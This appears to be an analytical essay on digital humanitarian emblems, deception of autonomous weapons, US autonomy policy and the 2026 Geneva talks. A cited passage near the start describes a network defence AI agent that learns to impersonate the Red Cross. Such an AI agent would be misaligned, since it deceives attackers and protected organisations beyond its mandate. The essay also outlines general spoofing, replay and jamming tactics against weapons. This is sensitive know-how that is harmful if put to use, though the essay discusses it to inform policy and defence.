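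Someone has to keep a copy of that evidence, but this conflicts with the requirement that hospitals be able to remove an emblem without leaving any sign of it. A signed copy in an enemy's archive would reveal that the emblem had existed, but without that copy a dishonest issuer could delete the emblem and deny having issued it. Fainchtein and colleagues leave it to each design to specify when a removed emblem may still be discoverable.

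The signature helps more against software that cheats without being told to. Kwik and Wiese described a defence agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross. Their article for the Lieber Institute recommends ADEM because such an agent is extremely unlikely to fake a certificate. The agent could still put up an unsigned imitation of a Red Cross website, which would fool an attacker who did not check for a signature. An army with its own medical service should also keep that service's signing keys where the agent cannot reach them.

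### Tests, standards and support by late 2026

NATO's cyber defence centre included ADEM in Crossed Swords, an exercise in attacking and defending networks. The exercise ran from 27 October to 7 November 2025, according to *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (Hoover). *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides by the exercise's director and his deputy, reports about 240 participants from 40 countries, but only lists ADEM among the research used. There seem to be no published results on whether the attacking teams looked for emblems or spared the computers that had them.

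The ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, and Swissinfo reports that several national Red Cross societies had already tried it. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) says that the prototype still needed testing, standardisation and validation. The question of who could certify an organisation as humanitarian, the first link in the chain of endorsements, was also open.

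The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems that began work in July 2025. A year later, the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page listed one adopted document, the requirements by Fainchtein and colleagues. Linker's specification was still an individual proposal, which would lapse that month unless he renewed it. The group's charter covers only assets with a domain name, while ADEM can also mark assets that have only a numerical address. That difference matters for medical devices, many of which may have no domain name of their own.

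The emblem has broad diplomatic support, but states have committed to little. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the 196 states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted by consensus a resolution that encourages the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem's "specific purpose and technical feasibility", as the RCRC Conference quotes it. Nearly 160 technology companies then promised to champion the emblem. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge* also commits them not to help any government carry out cyberattacks on civilians.

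Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* describes the next phase of the digital emblem project as a move from developing the concept to testing and implementing it. On 2 November 2026, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as one of its outstanding cases, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

The emblem would still have to be added to the law. D'Cunha and Vignati say the ICRC will explore that with states once the technical standards are finished, perhaps through an amendment to an existing treaty. Additional Protocol I has a streamlined procedure for updating its technical rules, but an amendment to it would not bind the United States or other states that are not parties. Hospitals and their data already have legal protection, so the emblem would only make that protection easier to see.

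The emblem may also do little against ordinary criminals, such as extortionists who attack indiscriminately, because they are not looking for lawful targets. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that helps protect aid organisations from cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that the emblem is a good solution mainly for targeted attacks in conflicts.

### From servers to vehicles

According to Linker, the ICRC chose ADEM for digital assets and intended to keep the painted emblems for physical ones. A rival design, published as IETF's *Digital Emblems* (2024), was meant to mark people, places and things as well as data. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed a signal that autonomous weapons could recognise on medical units and wounded soldiers.

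A server is much easier to mark than an ambulance. Anyone who connects to an address on the emblem reaches the computer the emblem describes, but a radio message identifying its sender as an ambulance does not show which vehicle sent it. An enemy could record a genuine signed message and replay it from a truck full of soldiers, and the signature would still be valid.

One remedy is to digitally sign the vehicle's position and the time. Suppose an ambulance moves at 20 metres a second and a weapon accepts messages up to 30 seconds old. The ambulance could be up to 600 metres from its signed position. Unless the message also gives the ambulance's course, the weapon has to spare every similar vehicle within that distance, including any truck that stays close to the ambulance. A shorter time limit reduces the distance but requires more frequent transmissions, and jamming or a hill could then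 make the ambulance appear to have lost its emblem.

The weapon could instead send a random number and ask the vehicle to sign it, so a recorded signal would fail. But sending the number would reveal the weapon to whatever it was inspecting. A 2024 problem statement published through the IETF includes visual codes and radio tags as options, which avoid a continuous broadcast. But they work only at short range, and someone could move a tag to another vehicle or photograph a code and reprint it.

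*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* raises the further problem that misuse of a digital emblem may be hard to detect or prove. People can photograph a painted red cross on an ammunition truck, but an autonomous drone with a poor radio link may spare a marked target without its operators ever knowing. Even if they find out, they may struggle to establish whether the mark was justified. The drone could store the signed message with pictures of the target and send both when it regains contact or returns. A loitering munition that destroys itself in its attack would need to send them before it attacks.

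### Marked targets

An emblem that reveals a hospital to a law-abiding enemy also reveals it to anyone who wants to attack hospitals. SecurityWeek reported concerns in 2022 that a digital emblem would identify "soft targets" and make it easier to attack them systematically. The ICRC's report that year, *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* by Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, concluded that the advantages outweighed the risks.

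The designers let each issuer weigh the risk and remove the emblem when the risk is too high. That is reasonable for a server, because its internet address does not necessarily reveal which building it is in. But for a field hospital near the front, a signed position would give an artillery unit the coordinates it needs, and even an encrypted radio signal can reveal where its transmitter is. A hospital that fears this can switch the signal off, but then an autonomous weapon that relies on the signal will not recognise the hospital.

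### People and hospitals without an emblem

A weapon that spares everything with a valid emblem might attack anything without one. The law does not allow this, because a hospital is protected for what it does, whether or not it has an emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati stress that the project will not change the underlying rules. The design also lets owners remove their emblems, so some protected assets may be unmarked.

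The temptation to treat a missing emblem as evidence that a vehicle is not medical would still grow as more hospitals adopted the emblem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are medical. If 60 of them send a valid emblem, 40 of the 940 vehicles without one are medical, or about 4%. If 95 send one, only 5 of the other 905 are medical, or about 0.6%. A designer might then decide that this evidence was good enough to rely on. The five medical vehicles whose transmitters had failed would be in more danger than before anyone had emblems.

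Even that evidence would not show whether the other 900 vehicles were military. A farmer in a pickup truck needs no authorisation to be protected, so he has no emblem and perhaps no device that could send one. If a weapon treated the lack of an emblem as suspicious, a system for protecting ambulances would make him less safe.

A soldier who surrenders is in a similar position because his status changes within seconds, so an authority can't certify it in advance as it can a hospital's. Even a signed version of the surrender beacon that Sparrow considers would prove that the beacon was genuine but not that the soldier holding it was sincere. A signal for the wounded would have the same limit unless a medic activated it after examining the soldier.

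## Policy on weapons that can be deceived: the US directive and the Geneva talks

Even a weapon that respected every digital emblem would have to judge the people and vehicles without one, and an opponent could deceive it about them. The core American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. States have discussed common rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

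### What the directive requires

The guidelines in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aim to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". This mainly concerns false positives, since a weapon that spares a fighter posing as a mourner has not engaged anyone. But some of the directive's requirements go beyond false positives.

The US directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In principle this covers every kind of deception. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, because no test can ensure this. If a weapon withstands 300 independent attempts to deceive it, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would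 succeed. But this applies only to the kinds of deception they tested, and an enemy will look for others, as the Marines did with their cardboard box.

Testing also compares a weapon's behavior with what its designers intended. Suppose they built an armed boat that only returns fire, and testers tow it away without shooting. The boat passes because it worked exactly as anticipated. Testing will reveal that the boat is vulnerable to hostile acts without gunfire only if someone asks whether its rules are too narrow.

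The directive also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity, and AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". These measures address printed patches, false signals and hacked video feeds, but not a man who raises his hands with a grenade under his coat. He has not interfered with the weapon, and its sensors show him accurately.

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intends. Scharre notes that the area limit was new in 2023. Such limits reduce the harm from a staged threat, since a decoy should not be able to lure the weapon into a village outside its area. They do not protect against feigned harmlessness, and an opponent who learns the limits can stay just outside the area or wait until the time runs out.

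If the weapon cannot keep within these limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. An opponent can remove the second option by jamming the operator link. If he also delays the engagement past its time limit, he stops the weapon without firing a shot. Ending the engagement is safer for bystanders, but not for troops who were relying on the weapon.

The US directive requires most new autonomous weapons to get approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if, among other things, the "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the officials considered. This is a good provision because it ties review to changes in the enemy's methods. If an unmodified weapon faces a new trick in the field, the directive relies on monitoring to show when more testing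 is necessary. Monitoring should catch a weapon that starts shooting at decoys, but it is much less likely to catch one that starts ignoring disguised fighters, because nothing visible happens.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones. Decoys like the Gerbera are meant to exhaust these defences. The exemption is understandable, since such systems rarely aim at people, but it means that the most obvious targets for baiting go through only ordinary procurement and testing.

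The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed craft such as the Saildrones, or cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a network defence agent that learned to pose as the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) adds that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how adaptive the adversaries in the department's tests are.

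### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had still not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. It does not seem to have published one since.

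An annual review could help, because opponents change their methods more often than the policy, which stood for ten years before its 2023 revision. But the Pentagon may shorten tests to field weapons sooner, a risk that US Senator Gallego (2026) raised in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Testing against an adaptive opponent is slow because the people playing the enemy have to fail, learn and try again. If testers run out of time, they will be tempted to keep the scripted trials and drop these extra rounds, which are the most likely to reveal a new deception.

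Senator Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts to "deliberately cause or exploit" autonomous weapons incidents, according to his office. He was concerned that an adversary could use such incidents to undermine American rights to bases and overflight in other countries. Kwik's hypothetical case shows how this might work. In it, patterned bags trick a turret into shooting villagers, and the adversary would gain if the host government then asked the Americans to leave.

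A second change affects counter-drone systems, the defences most exposed to decoys. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that speeds up their approval. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Each service must use other services' test results and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

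Delay gets people killed when drones are already attacking, as the memo recognises. Sharing results makes sense for questions such as whether a launcher is safe to handle, but less sense for deception, because a radar that can identify one country's decoys may fail against another's. How well the policy guards against deception depends largely on whether reviewers count a new enemy decoy as a material change.

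Congress could write firmer limits into law, which the Pentagon could not revise by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate panel's draft faces an uncertain path and the House version defers more to the Pentagon.

### What human approval can and cannot catch

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require someone to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

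In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The report also describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages moving to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

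Requiring approval lets a person veto strikes the software proposes. This can work well against staged threats, because the operator may notice that a machine gunner by the road is a mannequin. It does little against feigned harmlessness, because if the software has classified a fighter as a mourner, it proposes no strike and the operator may never look at him. To catch that mistake, someone has to watch what the software ignores, which takes far more people than checking what it flags.

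An operator can call for help when he sees a hostile act without gunfire, such as sailors attaching a tow line to his boat, even if the boat's rules do not count it as an attack. But he will see it only if the software alerts him or he is already watching.

An operator who accepts the machine's label without checking it adds nothing. Suppose a decoy that has fooled the software would fool 30% of operators who examined it properly, and that operators accept a share b of proposals on the label alone. The share of decoys they approve is then:

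b + (1 − b) × 0.3

If operators check every label, they approve 30% of the decoys. They approve 65% if they accept half the labels unchecked, and 93% if they accept nine in ten unchecked. The tendency to trust the machine is called automation bias. It is likely to grow as the software improves, because an operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one.

The directive calls for readily understandable controls, but controls that are easy to understand can still show only the word "tank" and a score. Operators need evidence the software did not use, or at least the original image, and they could record their own judgement before seeing the software's label. A force could also add known decoys to the targets operators review during exercises and count how many they approve.

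The war with Iran suggests how fast such decisions may come. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate, about one every 86 seconds, does not prove that anyone hurried, because seven people working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each target. The rate matters less than how many people checked the targets and what they could see. The US military does not seem to have published either, or how many of the proposed targets its staff rejected.

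The system's default matters a lot when time is short. Suppose the software proposes firing at every decoy and every real threat, and the operator has time to examine only 60% of them. Of those he examines, he rejects 70% of the decoys and 5% of the real threats.

| Default | Decoys fired at | Real threats fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only if the operator approves | 18% | 57% |
| Fire unless the operator objects | 58% | 97% |

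The first default is much better for a robot guarding a street, where the "decoy" may be a farmer with a shovel, while the second is better for a ship under missile attack. The doctrine's phrase "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" could describe the second default, and a wide shift towards that default would make staged threats considerably more effective.

Jamming creates a similar choice. If a weapon holds fire whenever it loses contact, an opponent can stop it from firing by jamming the link. If it continues without contact, the opponent can jam the link and then present a decoy, so the operator is cut off when most useful. Some developers, including the makers of Russia's later V2U drones, have already given up the link.

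A force can reduce the problem by allowing a weapon that is out of contact to finish only an attack that a person has already approved. The force would lose some targets, but an opponent could no longer make the weapon easier to deceive by jamming it.

### The Geneva text

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days over three years on possible elements of an international agreement. It could adopt only what every participating state accepted. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave the date of adoption as 4 September 2026. But the session ran into the early hours of 5 September, after he proposed that the delegates "stop the clock".

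The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood in December, had no provision on spoofing, decoys or interference. It recommended testing, including realistic simulations, but was weaker than the American directive because it did not mention an opponent who adapts. Several of its clauses would still have affected deception.

The most important clause prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The user of a munition that homes in on radar signals can anticipate that it will strike whatever sends a matching signal, but not where an opponent will place false transmitters. If reports show that the opponent has been putting them on apartment blocks, the user can no longer reasonably claim to anticipate the effects. On that reading, the clause would have prohibited using the munition there until the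 user found a way to avoid the decoys.

Another suggestion in the draft was to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. With a limit of three, one deception could cause at most three wrongful strikes per weapon before a person had to step in. But an opponent who learned the number could use up the allowance with three decoys and then attack.

Under another clause, a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance through machine learning during the mission. This would make it harder for an opponent to train a weapon to ignore processions by sending harmless ones past it. However, a trick that had worked once could keep working until a person intervened.

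By July 2026 the draft had come to require that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these requirements, along with tests in realistic and variable conditions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text mentions none of the four requirements, after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. The adopted text also dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

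According to IANS, diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified. Neither account mentions any clause on spoofing or interference in the final version.

The deletion of the word "reliable" may matter most for deception. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime partly because opponents use deceptive countermeasures, so a reliability requirement would have given other states a reason to ask how a weapon performs against such countermeasures. The deletion is also striking because the Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive repeats, include "reliable" and "traceable". A government can sincerely want reliable weapons without wanting other states to define "reliable", but if it alone sets the standard, it can relax that standard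 whenever it chooses.

### The dispute over human judgment and control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the US delegation objected to the phrase at an earlier session, saying that it was a new term, that the law of war did not require it, and that states understood it in different ways. The delegation wanted the group to spell out what existing law requires and add specific measures for applying it.

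This criticism of the phrase is fair. An operator who approves each shot exercises control, but so might a commander who sets an area and a time limit and then stops supervising. Specific measures such as human review of proposed targets would be clearer, but the American and Russian delegations had that measure removed.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final text still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law. States already differ over what they agreed to. Türkiye said on the last day, according to a transcript published by the United Nations, that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including "self-protection", within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

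Under Türkiye's reading, an armed boat could defend itself without further human approval if someone had authorized this before it sailed. An opponent could then provoke it to fire by staging an attack, and the text would not require a person to check whether the attack was real.

Before the text was adopted, the chair settled what counts as an autonomous weapon. He recorded that this depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The definition could therefore include drones such as the Hornet, which can reportedly attack without an operator even though Ukrainian policy requires one. This approach is sensible because a force under heavy jamming can change its policy quickly.

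### The decision of 21 November

The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any one of them could block it, because the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus.

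In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Campaigners were harsher, and one told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

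The delay leaves time to add language on deception. The group could, for example, take the directive's phrase about adaptive adversaries and apply it to every state's tests. The United States would find it awkward to call its own wording unworkable, though it might still object to making it binding.

### From deception to a ban

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue for a ban partly because programmers would have to anticipate an infinite number of deceptions. Their argument is strongest when combined with two other points. A trick that works on one weapon will probably work on every copy, and the owner's likely response endangers other people. For example, if fighters disguise themselves as mourners and the owner reprograms the weapons to stop sparing funerals, the weapons will kill real mourners.

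The danger of deception depends on how often it succeeds and what happens when it does. An infinite number of possible tricks does not mean that many will work. Soldiers can also be deceived in endless ways, and armies still use them as sentries.

The Sharkeys' argument also gives good grounds for banning weapons that hunt people in towns, but weak grounds for banning ships' guns that shoot down missiles. A weapon that hunts people in a town is exposed to every disguise the Sharkeys describe. A ship's gun will never have to tell mourners from fighters, and an opponent who fools it mostly just makes it waste ammunition.

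In a working paper, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians and people who are wounded or surrendering.

The ICRC's limits would remove some deceptions. Nobody would need to feign surrender, or kneel to pass as a child, in front of a weapon that never targets people. But a soldier could also walk up to such a weapon and disable it, and an army could move its ammunition in ordinary lorries, which the weapon could not attack because they are not military by nature. Dummy tanks would still draw fire. The limits would shift much of the harm from deception from bystanders to the force that uses the weapons, without making the weapons harder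 to deceive. That is a reasonable choice for an organisation that exists to protect victims of war, though some commanders would object.

Its demand for predictable effects can likewise help both a weapon's owner and the enemy. Because a munition that always dives on a certain radar signal is highly predictable, its owner can more easily keep it away from civilians, and the enemy can more easily lure it away from the real radar.

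Russia told the conference's preparatory committee that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also said that these weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The best argument for this position is that commanders must already verify targets as far as feasible and may not attack indiscriminately. If a commander learns that decoys are drawing his weapons onto civilians, he has to stop using those weapons there. Armies have also always faced deception, and states did not ban radar even though chaff could fool it.

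This is a serious argument, but it relies on people who may not know enough to do their duty. Commanders can stop a weapon from falling for a trick only after someone discovers the trick, and they will rarely hear about the fighters the weapon ignored. Testing would provide some of the missing knowledge, but armed forces keep most results secret, so each state has to trust that the others test honestly. A national policy also does little to bind the state that wrote it, since a president was able to order a rewrite of the American directive within 90 days.

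### Facts and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The Sharkeys and Arkin, for example, disagree about how far to trust a soldier's judgement over a machine's, which researchers could test by trying the same disguises on soldiers and machines. The closest test so far is DARPA's old wargame, which was too small to show whether software or a human staff was better at spotting feints. Better experiments could also measure how often operators reject a decoy that the software has accepted, and whether red teams find the tricks that enemies later use.

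Whether existing law already requires human control is a legal dispute. The new expert group could settle it if states agreed on the answer, but experiments could not.

They would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and for whom. Suppose experiments showed that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly kill five harmless people in every 1,000 encounters and machines kill two. Suppose also that about once in 100,000 encounters an opponent finds a trick that works on the whole fleet, and the machines kill another 200 people before anyone can switch them off. Over 100,000 encounters, the soldiers kill 500 people and the machines kill 400.

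People who accept the same figures could still disagree about whether to use the machines or the soldiers. Those who want the fewest deaths would choose the machines. Others might prefer the soldiers because they fear a disaster that an enemy can cause at a time of his choosing, or because they think each person in a weapon's sights is owed an individual judgement, an idea Sparrow considers. The soldiers at the checkpoint may have another reason to favour the machines, since the 400 and the 500 leave out soldiers who die when a hostile driver gets through.
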